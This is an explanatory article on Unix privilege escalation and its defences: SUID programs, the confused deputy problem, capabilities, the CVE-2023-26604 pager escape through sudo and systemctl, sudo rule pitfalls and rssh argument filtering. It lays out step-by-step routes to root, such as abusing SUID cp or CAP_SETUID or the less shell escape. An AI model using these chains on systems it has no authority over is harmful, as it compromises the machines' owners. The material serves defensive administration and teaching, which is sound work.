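Developers also responded to shell escapes by making versions of editors without them. System III could come with `red`, a restricted form of the line editor `ed`. According to Harris, it refused to run other commands or accept file names containing a slash. The ordinary `ed` behaved the same way only if SHELL was exactly `/bin/rsh`, so a restricted shell installed under another path would leave `ed` unrestricted. `vi` and its successor, Vim, have similar versions called `rvi` and `rvim`, which Stilwell says will "almost certainly" stop a user from opening a shell.

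Replacing `vi` with `rvim` would block the route Marek took, but it would not necessarily limit where he can save files. Nerenberg raised this problem about accounts for discussion groups, whose users need an editor to write their messages. He asked how many editors check with the shell whether the user may save to a given path. If the editor doesn't check, file permissions have to protect the startup files and every directory on PATH.

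A restricted editor also does not restrict the other programs on the list. Each program that can start another needs its own restricted version or a setting that disables this feature, and many have neither.

### Uses that remain

O'Reilly reports that people seldom use restricted shells because they are hard to set up correctly. But IBM's *Rsh command* still documents one for AIX, the company's version of Unix, and recommends it for sites that need a more controlled environment.

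Restricted mode can work when the permitted programs are very few and simple. If the directory held only `ls`, `cat`, `date` and `wc`, and the administrator had met GNU's other conditions, Marek would have no obvious way to start another program. He could still read every public file on the machine, so the account would suit a system whose public files are harmless. The mode can also keep cooperative users from accidentally changing to the wrong directory or overwriting a file.

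If the administrator does not trust the visitors, the limits have to come from elsewhere. O'Reilly's guide to guest users recommends giving each person a separate account with as few permissions as possible. It also suggests considering the restricted shell, remote access to particular commands without an interactive session, or a chroot jail, in which the kernel makes one directory look like the top of the file system. Nerenberg thought that chroot helped but made administration harder, and suggested comparing the effort of monitoring a restricted account with that of writing a program that offers only the necessary functions. For the institute's visitors, such a program would need to display the documents and save notes in one directory, and it would not have to start a shell.

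## SUID programs and the confused deputy

Marek's editor ran with his own rights, so his escape gave him nothing that other users lacked. Some programs have more rights than the people who run them, so their ordinary features can do much more damage. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the story "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

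### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix did. Its compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and a customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff also made the compiler record which language features people used, in a statistics file in SYSX. To permit that, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

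The same directory held BILL, the file of billing information. Tymshare lost its contents in four steps:

1. A customer who had learned the file's name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had the licence for SYSX and allowed the request.
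4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information.

The check in the third step passed because the system tested the compiler's rights instead of the customer's. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Confused Deputy*, reduce the check to whether the compiler can write to the billing file.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to put output there. It could refuse the name SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the debugging code was written, and some people had legitimate access to files in it. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files and, as usual with a denylist, staff would have had to change the compiler whenever they added one.

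The debugging code was correct when its programmer wrote it, but it became dangerous when staff gave the compiler the licence. To notice the danger, they would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer gave it the right to write the customer's files, and the licence gave it the right to write in SYSX. When the compiler opened a file, it had no way to specify which right to use. Hardy called it a confused deputy, a program led to use its own rights for a caller who lacks them.

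Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Hardy compared this to switching hats. If the compiler chose the customer's authority before opening the debugging file, a request for BILL would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and nobody saw an obvious way to extend the call to rights other than file access.

### Real and effective user IDs

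On Unix, the SUID ("set user ID") bit does a similar job to Tymshare's licence. Each process has two main user IDs, which are normally the same. According to the GNU C Library manual, the effective user ID determines what the process may do, and the real user ID identifies the user who created it. When execve loads a SUID program, the kernel changes the effective ID to that of the file's owner and leaves the real ID unchanged.

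The standard example is `passwd`, which changes a user's password. Ines's encrypted password is on one line of `/etc/shadow`, and file permissions apply to whole files, so the kernel cannot let her write only her own line. `passwd` therefore belongs to root and has the SUID bit set. When Ines runs it, its real ID is 1004 and its effective ID is 0, so the kernel lets it write anywhere in the file. The program itself asks for her current password, uses the real ID to identify her, and changes only her line.

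The arrangement depends on code written for this purpose, and the file copier `cp` has none. Suppose an administrator marks `cp` as SUID root so that a colleague can make backups without help. It now opens every file with root's rights, for every user who runs it. Ines can copy `/etc/shadow` over a file of her own and read the encrypted passwords. She can also copy an edited list of accounts over the original, giving her own account user ID 0. `cp` works as it did before. Like Tymshare's debugging code, it became dangerous only when an administrator gave it more rights.

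`find` is worse because it can run a command on each file it finds. The command runs as a child of `find`, so it inherits the effective ID of 0. Ines can choose the command, so she no longer needs a SUID program that already does what she wants.

Even programs written to run as SUID make these mistakes. A SUID root program has to set its effective ID to the user's every time it opens the user's files, then switch back to root's afterwards. openSUSE's *Multiple Security Issues in Screen* (2025) describes one such failure in `screen`, a program that keeps terminal sessions running after the user disconnects. Some systems install it as SUID root so that several users can share a session.

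Screen can log a session to a file the user names. Version 5.0.0 dropped root privileges when it first opened the log, but if the file disappeared, Screen reopened it as root. A user could therefore replace the log with a symbolic link to a protected system file, and Screen would add the session's text to that file. The error arose in an old clean-up, when a developer removed a function for opening the log securely because it seemed unnecessary. Arch Linux, one of the affected systems, removed the SUID bit from Screen in response.

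### Shells that give up borrowed rights

According to GNU's manual for Bash, when the shell starts with different real and effective user IDs, it sets the effective ID back to the real one unless the caller adds the option `-p`. If Ines tells a SUID copy of `find` to start Bash without `-p`, she therefore gets an ordinary shell.

Bash does this to limit the damage from carelessly written SUID programs. Programmers often run another program by passing a command line to the library functions `system` or `popen`, which hand it to the system's standard shell, `/bin/sh`. Ormandy (2013), in *[PATCH] implement privmode support in dash* gave an example from VMware's tools. The SUID program `vmware-mount` used `popen` to run `lsb_release`, which reports the version of Linux, by its bare name. The shell therefore searched for it in the directories listed in PATH, which the user controls. A user could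 write a program called `lsb_release`, put its directory first in PATH, and have it run as root. If the shell had first dropped the borrowed rights, it would have run the user's program with only the user's own rights.

According to Ormandy, Bash had behaved this way since about 1996, and so had pdksh, the standard shell on many other systems. Debian's shells did not behave this way. Stefano (2012) found a patch in Debian's version of Bash that kept the rights when the shell ran under the name `sh`. The patch included a comment from Bash's maintainer, Chet Ramey, refusing to adopt it.

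The argument for keeping the rights was that some SUID programs deliberately ran privileged commands through a shell and would otherwise stop working. Ormandy found only two such programs in Ramey's notes, one for dial-up connections and one for sending mail in batches. He added that Debian's change had let users gain root's rights through them, which he considered much worse than a broken package. Debian's package of dash, the small shell it uses as `/bin/sh`, now includes *Implement privmode*, a patch by Ormandy and van Dijk (2013) that drops the rights by default. The Launchpad bug report *dash does not drop privileges when euid != uid* lists the problem as fixed in both Debian and Ubuntu.

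McVittie (2013), in *[PATCH] implement privmode support in dash*, called the change useful but noted that it does nothing when a SUID program directly starts a program that is not a shell. That program has no reason to compare its IDs, and it runs with root's rights. McVittie thought that every SUID program should pass its environment through an allowlist, because its libraries and helper programs, unlike the SUID program itself, may not be written with hostile callers in mind. Linux man-pages' *system(3)* advises programmers not to call `system` from a privileged program. It recommends starting programs directly, with functions that do not search PATH.

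This is why GTFOBins records whether a program goes through a shell. The statistics language R runs commands through `system`, which starts `/bin/sh` without `-p`, so on most systems the shell drops root's rights before it reads the user's command. `agetty`, which prepares terminals for logins, starts its login program directly, so a user who names a shell as that program can also pass `-p` and keep root's rights.

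None of this protects against a shell started through sudo. sudo is a SUID program, but it normally sets both the real and effective user IDs to 0 before it starts the permitted command, so there is no difference for the shell to detect.

### Root's power in pieces

`passwd` needs to write one file, but its SUID bit gives it all of root's power. Linux capabilities are meant to avoid this, so that an attacker who takes over a program with a few capabilities can do less damage than with one that runs as root. According to the Linux man page *capabilities(7)*, the kernel has had capabilities since version 2.2 and has let them be attached to program files since version 2.6.24.

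Some capabilities are effective at limiting a program's privileges to what it needs. Only privileged processes may listen on network ports below 1024, where web servers normally wait for connections. A web server with CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE can listen on one of these ports without gaining special access to files.

CAP_SETUID, the power to change user IDs, is riskier. Suppose a laboratory has a scheduler, written in Python, that must run each job under the account of the person who submitted it. That looks like a much smaller power than root's, so the administrator attaches CAP_SETUID to the Python interpreter. (Attaching it to the scheduler's own script would have no effect, because the program that the kernel actually loads is the interpreter.) Every user of the machine can run Python, and Ines can get from there to root as follows:

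1. She runs a short Python program of her own. The process has user ID 1004 and one capability.
2. The program asks the kernel to change its user IDs to 0. The kernel checks for CAP_SETUID, finds it and agrees.
3. The program calls execve to start a shell. The kernel normally gives a process with user ID 0 the full set of capabilities when it starts a new program, so the shell has all of root's power.

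The shell does not drop these rights, because its real and effective IDs are both 0. The administrator could have avoided the problem by running the scheduler as a service that users cannot modify and leaving the shared interpreter unchanged.

*SUID-less NixOS / NoNewPrivileges* (2026), a blog post about the Linux distribution NixOS, lists four capabilities besides CAP_SETUID as more or less equal to root. Among them are CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, which lets a process rewrite the password file, and CAP_SETFCAP, which lets a process attach any capability to any program. According to the Linux man-pages, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which covers everything from mounting disks to setting the machine's name, could plausibly be called "the new root", and kernel developers should not add to it.

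Capabilities also don't solve the confused deputy problem. A copy program with CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE opens whatever file its caller names, just as the SUID version did.

### Passing the right together with the name

Hardy's remedy is also called a "capability", but the word has a different meaning. A Linux capability belongs to a process and applies to every object of some kind. Hardy's capability, now usually called an object capability, refers to one object and includes the right to use it. A process cannot create such a capability for itself and has to receive it from an existing holder.

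In the compiler's case, Tymshare's staff would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have supplied another for the debugging file instead of a name. The compiler would have used the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A customer without a capability for BILL would have had nothing to pass, even if they knew the file's name. The compiler would also have needed no licence for the rest of SYSX. GNU's *confused deputy*, a short note, makes the general point that the problem can arise when a system separates designating an object from authorising its use.

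Unix already has something close to this. UT Austin's slides present a file descriptor, the number by which a process refers to an open file, as a capability. When Ines sent the output of `sort` to `/tmp/sorted`, her shell opened the file with her rights and `sort` received it already open. If Tymshare's compiler had received its debugging file this way, the customer's shell would have had to open BILL, and the system would have refused. Screen now passes the user's open terminal to a shared session in the same way. It used to make the terminal briefly writable by everyone so that the session could connect to it, and openSUSE found that this old code was still in place and let other users read what someone typed.

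Before building such a system, Hardy and his colleagues feared that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage. He reports that their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. The paper gives no measurements, and Hardy worked for the company that developed KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system. He also warns that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages, which is a risk for any attempt to improve Unix gradually.

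Some capability designs may not remove the confused deputy problem. They let a program combine two capabilities to do something that neither permits alone, which is called rights amplification. A participant in *Confused Deputy*, an online discussion, recalled an edge case in which this might bring the problem back, depending on the exact rules.

Conill (2025), in *Rethinking sudo with object capabilities*, tried the idea on an ordinary Linux system. Her tool, capsudo, has no SUID program. The administrator starts a small background service with the necessary rights and ties it to one command. The service listens on a socket, a special file through which processes exchange messages, and runs the command for anyone who can open the socket. A program that manages USB sticks might receive one socket for mounting a particular device and another for unmounting it. Anyone with access to a socket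 can also create a more restricted one for somebody else, but not a less restricted one.

capsudo does not go as far as Hardy's design. In Conill's example, the administrator fixes the device but the caller still gives the mount point as a name, and the service interprets that name with root's rights. A caller who chose `/etc` could hide the system's password files behind those on the stick. Conill mentions passing files that are already open as a possible later refinement.

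Readers raised more practical objections. In a forum thread on *Rethinking sudo with object capabilities*, one pointed out that every program a user runs, including a web browser, could use that user's sockets without a password, whereas sudo typically asks for one. Another preferred a text file of rules because it is easier to check than a collection of running services. davexunit and srazkvt replied that the choice of interface is separate from the choice between capabilities and access lists, and that doas, the smaller sudo alternative this reader had in mind, is still a SUID program.

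### Switching SUID off

Linux can also disable the SUID mark for part of a system. Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* describes a setting, available since version 3.5, that any process can turn on for itself. The process's children inherit the setting, it stays on through execve, and no process can turn it off. Once it is on, execve grants no rights that the process did not already have. SUID programs still start, but with the user's own effective ID, and capabilities attached to files have no effect. If Ines's login session had this flag, the SUID copy of `cp` would give her no extra rights.

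The flag also makes it safe to let ordinary users install seccomp filters, which restrict the system calls a process and its children may make. Without the flag, a user could install a filter and then start a SUID program under it, interfering with a program that runs as root. Sandboxes, including those for AI agents, often use the flag and seccomp filters together. The flag does not affect rights that a process gains without execve. A process that is already privileged can still change its user ID, and an unprivileged one can still receive an open file from another process or ask a privileged service to act on its behalf.

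Setting the flag for a whole system would also disable `passwd` and sudo, so developers first have to replace them. Fedora announced in 2010 that it would try to remove SUID files. In *Fedora to (try to) remove setuid files for F15*, marcH (2010) quoted an objection that programs such as sudo would still need CAP_SETUID or something similar, which an attacker could turn into full privileges.

Recent projects avoid this by moving the privileged work into services that start with root's rights and accept requests. *SUID-less NixOS / NoNewPrivileges* treats sudo as solved, because systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems, includes a replacement called `run0`. A set of services called account-utils can handle password changes but, according to the post, is probably not mature enough for production. The post has no replacement yet for the SUID program that lets ordinary users mount certain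 file systems, which many desktop applications need. Machines without interactive users could soon run with the flag on throughout, according to the post. openSUSE has a prototype for servers that run containers, and a project at its Hack Week 25 set out to extend this to desktops.

A privileged service is still a deputy that can misuse its rights for a caller. But it does not inherit the caller's environment, so a PATH trick like the one used on `vmware-mount` does not work against it.

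Removing SUID programs also does not protect against kernel flaws. In *SUID needs to go*, bluca (2026) cited a newly published kernel flaw as another reason to abolish them. A second reader replied that an attacker could use the same flaw to alter the system's copy of the password file. A few weeks later, Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026) reported a different flaw that let ordinary users run commands as root. Qualys exploited it through both a SUID program and a background service that had run as root from the start.

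## A sudo rule that allowed a status command

sudo is itself a SUID root program, but it consults a rules file before it uses its rights. An administrator can permit a single command with fixed arguments, so a sudo rule ought to be much safer than a SUID mark on the same program. CVE-2023-26604 is a case in which a very narrow rule still gave away all of root's power. (A CVE number identifies a publicly reported vulnerability.) The rule permitted a command that only displays information.

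### Reading a rule

Suppose Ines looks after a website on a machine called `web1`. The web server, nginx, runs as a background service under systemd, and she needs to check whether it is working. The administrator writes this rule:

`ines web1 = (root) /usr/bin/systemctl status nginx.service`

Debian's *sudoers*, a copy of the manual page for sudo's rules, gives the pattern as "who where = (as_whom) what".

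| Part of the rule | Meaning | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| `ines` | The user who may use the rule | A name after `%` stands for a group. |
| `web1` | The machine where the rule applies | `ALL` stands for every machine. |
| `(root)` | The account that the command runs as | If the administrator leaves this out, sudo assumes root. |
| `/usr/bin/systemctl` | The program, by its full path | A directory with a slash at the end permits every program directly inside it. |
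| `status nginx.service` | The arguments | If the rule lists none, the user may add any. A pair of double quotes, `""`, permits none. |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Shortening the rule to `/usr/bin/systemctl` would make it look simpler, but it would let Ines do much more, such as stop the web server or switch off the machine.

When Ines types `sudo systemctl status nginx.service`, sudo looks for a matching rule. If several match, it uses the last one, even if an earlier one is more specific. It then prompts for Ines's password, not root's, and by default does not prompt again in that terminal for 15 minutes. It logs the command, sets its user IDs to 0 and starts `systemctl`.

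By default, sudo also gives the program a new environment with few of the user's variables. A guest in a restricted shell can set PAGER to any program he chooses, but Ines's value of PAGER does not reach `systemctl`. Administrators can turn this protection off. In *Friendly sudo reminder*, Huff (2011) complained about sites that let large groups run a logging script as root and also told sudo to keep every variable. One of those variables makes a program load a library the user wrote, so anybody in the group could run any code as root.

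### The pager opens as root

Ines's rule had none of these mistakes. On a system with a version of systemd before 247, she could still become root in four steps:

1. She runs the permitted command. The program and arguments match the rule exactly, so sudo starts `systemctl` as root.
2. `systemctl` collects the service's state and its latest log messages. The text has more lines than her terminal can show. If it doesn't, she can make the window smaller.
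3. `systemctl` forks, and the child starts `less` to display the text. `less` inherits user ID 0.
4. She uses the shell escape in `less`. The new shell keeps root's rights, as shells started through sudo do, and she now controls the machine.

sudo took part only in the first step, and with its usual settings its log contains one entry, for the status command. This is the kind of chain that GTFOBins records with its inherit links.

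The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2023-26604* (2023) attributes the vulnerability to systemd not setting the environment variable `LESSSECURE` to 1. That setting puts `less` into a secure mode, which disables its commands for starting other programs and for opening or creating other files.

systemd's developers had repaired the flaw in 2020, in two stages. Poettering (2020), in *pager*, a patch dated 31 August, set the variable whenever a systemd tool opened a pager. But only `less` obeys it, and other pagers, including the popular `more`, keep their shell escapes. Jędrzejewski-Szmek (2020), in *pager*, a patch dated 7 October, therefore made the tools refuse every pager except `less` when they need secure mode. It also stopped them from using secure mode all the time. They now turned it on when the owner of the login session was not the user that the tool was running as.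 Ines's session belongs to user 1004 and `systemctl` runs as user 0, so her pager would open in secure mode. systemd's *NEWS*, the project's release notes, lists the change under version 247, which came out on 26 November 2020.

The comparison later stopped working on many desktop computers. Jędrzejewski-Szmek (2025), in *pager*, explains that desktops now usually start the user's programs as services, so the shell in a terminal window does not belong to a login session. When the user runs sudo there, sudo may create a new session that belongs to root. `systemctl` then compares root with root, so it leaves secure mode off. The 2025 patch adds a check for SUDO_UID, a variable in which sudo records the caller's user ID.

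Jędrzejewski-Szmek decided against turning on secure mode for everybody, which would have been simpler, because people who run `systemctl` directly may want to save its output to a file from the pager. The new documentation describes the automatic check as a convenience that covers only the most common ways of gaining privileges, and recommends that administrators set secure mode themselves or disable the pager.

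Older systems got the repairs late. In April 2026, TuxCare's *[CLSA-2026:1777378650] Fix CVE(s): CVE-2023-26604* (2026) announced a patch for Ubuntu 20.04's systemd that uses the comparison from 2020. Jędrzejewski-Szmek (2026), in *pager*, provides a version of the SUDO_UID check for older systemd packages, dated 17 June 2026.

### How long people had known

NVD published its entry on 3 March 2023, more than two years after version 247, but the general danger had been documented much earlier. In *Sudo in Linux*, Steve T (2008) answered a question on sudo's mailing list by quoting the manual of the time, which already named "paginators" among the common programs with shell escapes. Vulners' *RH:CVE-2023-26604* lists an article on dangerous sudo rules that Compass Security published in October 2012.

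Poettering wrote the first patch for this behaviour in `systemctl` in response to issue 5666 in systemd's public issue tracker. The developers therefore knew about it by August 2020 at the latest, about two and a half years before it received a CVE number.

### The rule, the pager or systemctl

Red Hat's *CVE-2023-26604* rates the flaw as moderate because it depends on a sudo rule that is not there by default and that an attacker cannot add. Red Hat scores it 6.3 on CVSS, the usual ten-point severity scale, while NVD scores it 7.8. They disagree about how difficult the attack is and whether it can alter data. The need for that sudo rule supports Red Hat's higher difficulty rating. It is hard to see why Red Hat judges that the attack does not affect data integrity, since someone with a root shell can change almost any file.

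Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-26604* (2023) gives the flaw low priority and notes that systemd's developers did not consider it a vulnerability. Ubuntu's security team thought administrators were unlikely to grant access to `systemctl` through sudo. They expected administrators to use polkit, a service that decides which users may ask privileged programs for particular actions. NVD calls such sudo rules "plausible", but neither source gives figures.

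It is reasonable to blame the rule, because Ines may not have needed sudo at all. According to Ubuntu's note, the `systemctl` commands that open a pager can run without root's rights. `status` also displays a service's log messages, which ordinary users often cannot read, but the administrator could have added her to the group that can read the system log. Even so, the danger was not obvious from the rule. To see it, the administrator had to know that `systemctl` opens a pager, that the pager has a shell escape, and that both run as root.

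The design of `less` is harder to fault, because its shell escape is an intended feature and it offers a secure mode for situations like this one. Its user IDs don't show that Ines is not supposed to be root, because sudo has set both to 0.

Poettering blamed sudo, saying the patch addressed "a genuine design flaw of sudo" that systemd should not have to deal with. By default, sudo does let a program it has checked start any other program. But many permitted programs need helper programs to do their work, and sudo has no general way to identify those helpers.

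`systemctl` was nevertheless the best place to fix the problem, because it opened an interactive program that the user had not asked for, and its developers knew that people ran it through sudo. One change there protected machines with many different sudo rules. It does not help with rules that allow other programs that open pagers, such as `git` and `man`, so for those an administrator has to rely on sudo's own defences.

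### Exact arguments and wildcards

Listing the exact arguments kept Ines from stopping the web server or looking at other services. It didn't restrict what she did in the pager, because she typed her commands into `less` after sudo had finished checking. The administrator could have turned the pager off by permitting only `systemctl --no-pager status nginx.service`. Ines would then have had to type the command exactly as written and scroll back through the terminal to read a long report.

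Exact arguments are impractical when a file name changes from day to day, so administrators often put wildcards in their rules. The current sudo manual, as published by Arch Linux, shows what can go wrong with this one:

`%operator ALL = /bin/cat /var/log/messages*`

The administrator wants the group `operator` to read the system log and its older parts, such as `messages.1`, so the rule allows `cat` on `messages*`. But sudo joins all the arguments into one string before comparing them with the rule, and the star matches any characters, including spaces and slashes. An operator can therefore add `/etc/shadow` after the log's file name, and `cat` will print it as root.

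Since version 1.9.10, sudo has also accepted regular expressions, a more precise notation for patterns. The manual suggests replacing the argument with `^/var/log/messages[^[:space:]]*$`, which excludes spaces and so permits only one file name. But it still allows slashes, so if the log directory had a subdirectory called `messages-old`, an operator could give a path that enters it and then uses `..` to reach any other file on the machine. An administrator can prevent this by excluding slashes from that part of the pattern too.

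Another of the manual's examples lets a user, John, change every password except root's. Debian's copy says that wildcards cannot express this safely. The star would also match further options, whereas a regular expression can limit the match to a single word of letters, digits and underscores. The regular expression works as intended, but John can still gain full sudo rights by changing the password of a colleague who has them and logging in as that colleague.

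sudo compares text and knows nothing about what the arguments mean to the program. For anything complicated, the manual recommends doing the checks outside the rules file, in a script.

### Exclusions and copied pagers

In 2008, Valdemir Santos asked sudo's mailing list how to stop users from starting a shell through `vi`. Santos had used exclamation marks, which exclude commands in a sudo rule, to block four paths where the editor might be installed, but the users still needed some editor.

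Exclusions are most tempting when a user may run everything else. The sudoers manual gives the example `bill ALL = ALL, !SU, !SHELLS`, where `SU` stands for programs that switch users and `SHELLS` for a list of shells. Bill can copy a shell to a new name and run the copy as root, because the exclusion applies to the original path. The manual therefore calls such restrictions "advisory at best".

A narrower rule in the same manual has a similar weakness. It lets a user called Jill run any program in `/usr/bin` except those on the same two lists. The file copier `cp` is normally in that directory, so Jill can use it as root to copy a shell there under another name, and then run the copy under the same rule. She can also run any scripting language interpreter in the directory.

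The problem extends to settings that apply only to listed programs. An example in the manual turns on NOEXEC for three pagers, which stops them from starting other programs. Lucas (2013), in *Question on noexec vs pagers & shell escapes*, asked the mailing list about a user who may run every command. Such a user could copy `more` to the temporary directory and run the copy through sudo. The copy has a different path, so NOEXEC doesn't apply to it, and its shell escape works. According to the current manual, the setting will not effectively constrain users who may run everything.

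Lucas wondered whether the only safe way was to reverse the list, turning on NOEXEC for all commands and making exceptions for those that need to start others. This solves the problem of copies, because a program under a new name is not among the exceptions. But a user who may run any program as root can still overwrite the sudo rules with `cp`, which doesn't start another program. The two exceptions in Lucas's example also include `visudo`, which opens the sudo rules in an editor.

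### Editing files with sudoedit

Suppose Ines also has to change the login greeting in `/etc/motd`. If a rule lets her run `vi /etc/motd` as root, she can start a root shell from `vi` or use it to open and change any other file.

With a rule for `sudoedit /etc/motd`, sudo makes a temporary copy of the file for Ines to edit. It starts her editor with her own user ID, waits for her to finish and then copies the changed text back with root's rights. A shell she starts from the editor is an ordinary shell under her account, and the editor can open only files she could already open. She can also keep her usual editor settings. Those settings may contain commands, so it would be dangerous to let an editor running as root read them.

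sudoedit breaks very little. Since version 1.8.15, it has refused by default to open symbolic links, which may inconvenience administrators who use them for configuration files. Without this restriction, a user who could write to a file's directory might replace the file with a link to `/etc/shadow`. Wildcards in sudoedit rules do not match slashes either, so a pattern for one directory does not extend to those below it.

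sudoedit does not check the edited text. This is harmless if the file holds only a greeting, but many configuration files name programs that a service runs as root, and a user who may edit one of those files can name a program of her own. sudoedit also works only for editing, so it doesn't help a user who needs to see a status report.

### Stopping child programs with NOEXEC

The NOEXEC tag goes in front of a command in a rule. According to the manual that Steve T quoted, sudo originally used an environment variable to load a library into the permitted program. The library replaced the functions for starting programs with versions that returned an error. A statically linked program, which contains its own copies of those functions, was not affected. On Linux, sudo now uses a seccomp filter, so the kernel refuses the system call itself.

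NOEXEC would have protected Ines's status rule. `systemctl` tries several pagers in turn and, if none will start, prints the text without one. She could still have read the report in the terminal, though she couldn't have scrolled through it in `less`.

Other programs work less well. A shell script can do little if it cannot start any programs, and `visudo` is useless without an editor, so an administrator has to test each command with the tag on.

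The more serious limitation is that NOEXEC controls only the starting of programs. In the manual's example, a user called Aaron may run `more` and `vi` as root with the tag:

`aaron shanty = NOEXEC: /usr/bin/more, /usr/bin/vi`

Aaron cannot start a shell from `vi`, but he can use it to edit the sudoers file and give himself permission to run any command. He can then start a root shell directly with sudo. The manual says that restricting shell escapes "is not a panacea" for this reason, and recommends sudoedit for editing files.

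Secure mode in `less` is stricter than NOEXEC because it also blocks the commands that open and create files. With only NOEXEC, `less` running as root cannot start a shell but can still display `/etc/shadow`.

The tag also has no effect on programs that other processes start. If Ines could run `systemctl` with any arguments, she could use it to make systemd start a service that runs her own program as root. The filter on `systemctl` would not apply to that program, because systemd is a separate process that has been running since the machine booted.

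### Checking child programs with intercept

NOEXEC refuses every child program. The intercept feature, which arrived with sudo 1.9.8 in 2021, compares each one with the user's rules and starts it only if they permit it. There are two ways of doing this:

- The older method loads a library into the program, which passes each request back to sudo. It misses statically linked programs. sudo also refuses by default to run SUID programs in this mode, because the system normally ignores such libraries when it starts them.
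- The newer method, available on Linux, uses the kernel's tracing feature to stop a process when it calls execve. It covers statically linked programs too, but misses a related system call, execveat. Debuggers do not work under it because they need the tracing feature for themselves.

Both methods leave a short interval between sudo's check and the start of the program. A user who can run her own code might change the arguments in that interval. The tracing method, since version 1.9.12, rechecks the command and arguments just before the new program begins to run, but the library method does not.

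Sudo's introduction to the intercept feature describes some unexpected failures. With intercept on, `vipw`, which edits the list of accounts, could not open its editor, although `visudo` worked. When all shells were excluded, sudo also refused to run the harmless command `ls` from inside `vi`, because `vi` starts commands through a shell. According to the manual, the checks can also slow down scripts that start many programs.

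With Ines's status rule, intercept would at first have had the same result as NOEXEC. When `systemctl` tried to start `less`, sudo would have found no rule allowing her to run it as root. The administrator could then add `less` without arguments to her permitted commands, since that is how `systemctl` starts it. The pager would open, and sudo would refuse any shell she tried to start from it. But Ines could now also run `less` directly through sudo by piping text into it. That copy would not be in the secure mode that systemd sets, so she could use it to read any file on the machine.

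Like NOEXEC, intercept does not control which files a program reads or writes. It also cannot check a shell's built-in commands or redirections. The related `log_subcmds` setting uses the same mechanism to record child programs without blocking them. It would not have stopped Ines, but the log would have shown a shell starting under `systemctl status`.

### The rewrite in Rust

sudo-rs is a new version of sudo written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. Ubuntu made it the default in version 25.10, released in October 2025. The language doesn't make a careless rule any safer, because a pager that starts a shell on request involves no memory error. What matters for these cases is which of sudo's features the developers kept and how they built them.

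When Ubuntu adopted it, sudo-rs did not support wildcards in a command's arguments. An administrator therefore could not write the faulty rule for reading logs, and had to list each permitted file or move the check into a script. This prevents a common mistake, but an organisation with many rules that use these wildcards has to rewrite them before it can switch.

On Linux, sudo-rs implements NOEXEC with a seccomp filter, as the original sudo does. The filter recognises system calls by number, and execve has different numbers on different processor architectures. Many 64-bit machines can also run 32-bit programs, which use another set of numbers, so the filter has to cover both. *Release 0.2.8* (2025), published on 4 August, fixed a bug that allowed some shell escapes despite NOEXEC on systems that support several architectures.

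The same release added sudoedit, a safer way to edit protected files, which earlier versions lacked. It also corrected the command that lists a user's rules, which had left out the NOEXEC tag. Before that, an administrator could not tell from the list whether a pager was restricted.

The list had also left out APPARMOR_PROFILE, an option that makes sudo-rs start a command under a named set of AppArmor rules, called a profile. A profile can limit which files the command may open, even as root, which NOEXEC and intercept can't do. But the administrator has to find out which files the command needs and write a profile that permits only those.

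## rssh and the attempt to filter arguments

Listing exact arguments is as impractical for a file-transfer account as it is for a sudo rule on changing log files. Derek Martin wrote rssh for such accounts. It lets a user copy files to and from a server with a few permitted programs, and tries to recognise dangerous arguments. Martin and the people who packaged rssh for Linux distributions repaired this filter several times between 2005 and 2019, then abandoned it.

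### What the server runs during a copy

SSH is the standard way to log in to another machine over an encrypted connection. Suppose a supplier called Okafor uploads a price list every night with `scp`, which copies files over SSH. His computer logs in to the server and sends a request to start a second copy of `scp` there, which receives the data and writes the file. The server passes this request as a line of text to the account's login shell. If that is an ordinary shell, Okafor can send any other command instead.

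rssh takes the shell's place. Martin's manual page *rssh* lists five programs that it can permit: `scp`, the file-transfer program `sftp`, `rsync`, which copies only what has changed, `rdist`, which keeps files identical on several machines, and `cvs`, which stores versions of source code. Debian's package adds `svnserve`, for the version-control system Subversion. The administrator chooses which of them a user gets. Unlike Bash's restricted mode, rssh offers no interactive session, and it refuses all other commands.

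Okafor's `scp` normally builds the request, but he can bypass it and tell SSH exactly which `scp` command to run on the server (Grigorescu, 2019, *rssh Vulnerability*). rssh therefore has to treat every argument as possibly hostile.

Martin originally wanted to support only `scp` and `sftp`. *rssh frequently asked questions*, on the project's website, rejects requests for more commands because the result "would essentially be bash". Version 2.2.0 nevertheless added `cvs`, `rdist` and `rsync`, according to a change log on Launchpad. In January 2005, Martin (2005) announced version 2.2.3, which checked the arguments to block a way of running arbitrary commands.

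### Searching for forbidden letters

The arguments matter because several of the permitted programs can start a helper program that the user chooses. For example, `rsync` normally starts `ssh` to connect to another machine, but with the option `-e`, also written `--rsh`, it starts whatever program the user names instead.

The filter was a denylist of such options. In the version that Martin (2006), in *util.c*, published, rssh handled a request in four steps:

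1. It compared the beginning of the line with the names of the permitted programs.
2. It looked for a hyphen after a space and searched the letters that followed for a forbidden one. This was `S` for `scp`, `P` for `rdist`, and `e` for `cvs` and `rsync`. For `rsync` it also searched the line for `--rsh=`.
3. If it found nothing forbidden, it split the line into words and performed expansions, much as a shell does. Martin (2005), in *argvec.c*, used a standard library function for this and told it to refuse command substitution, which would run a command inside the line.
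4. It started the program by its full path.

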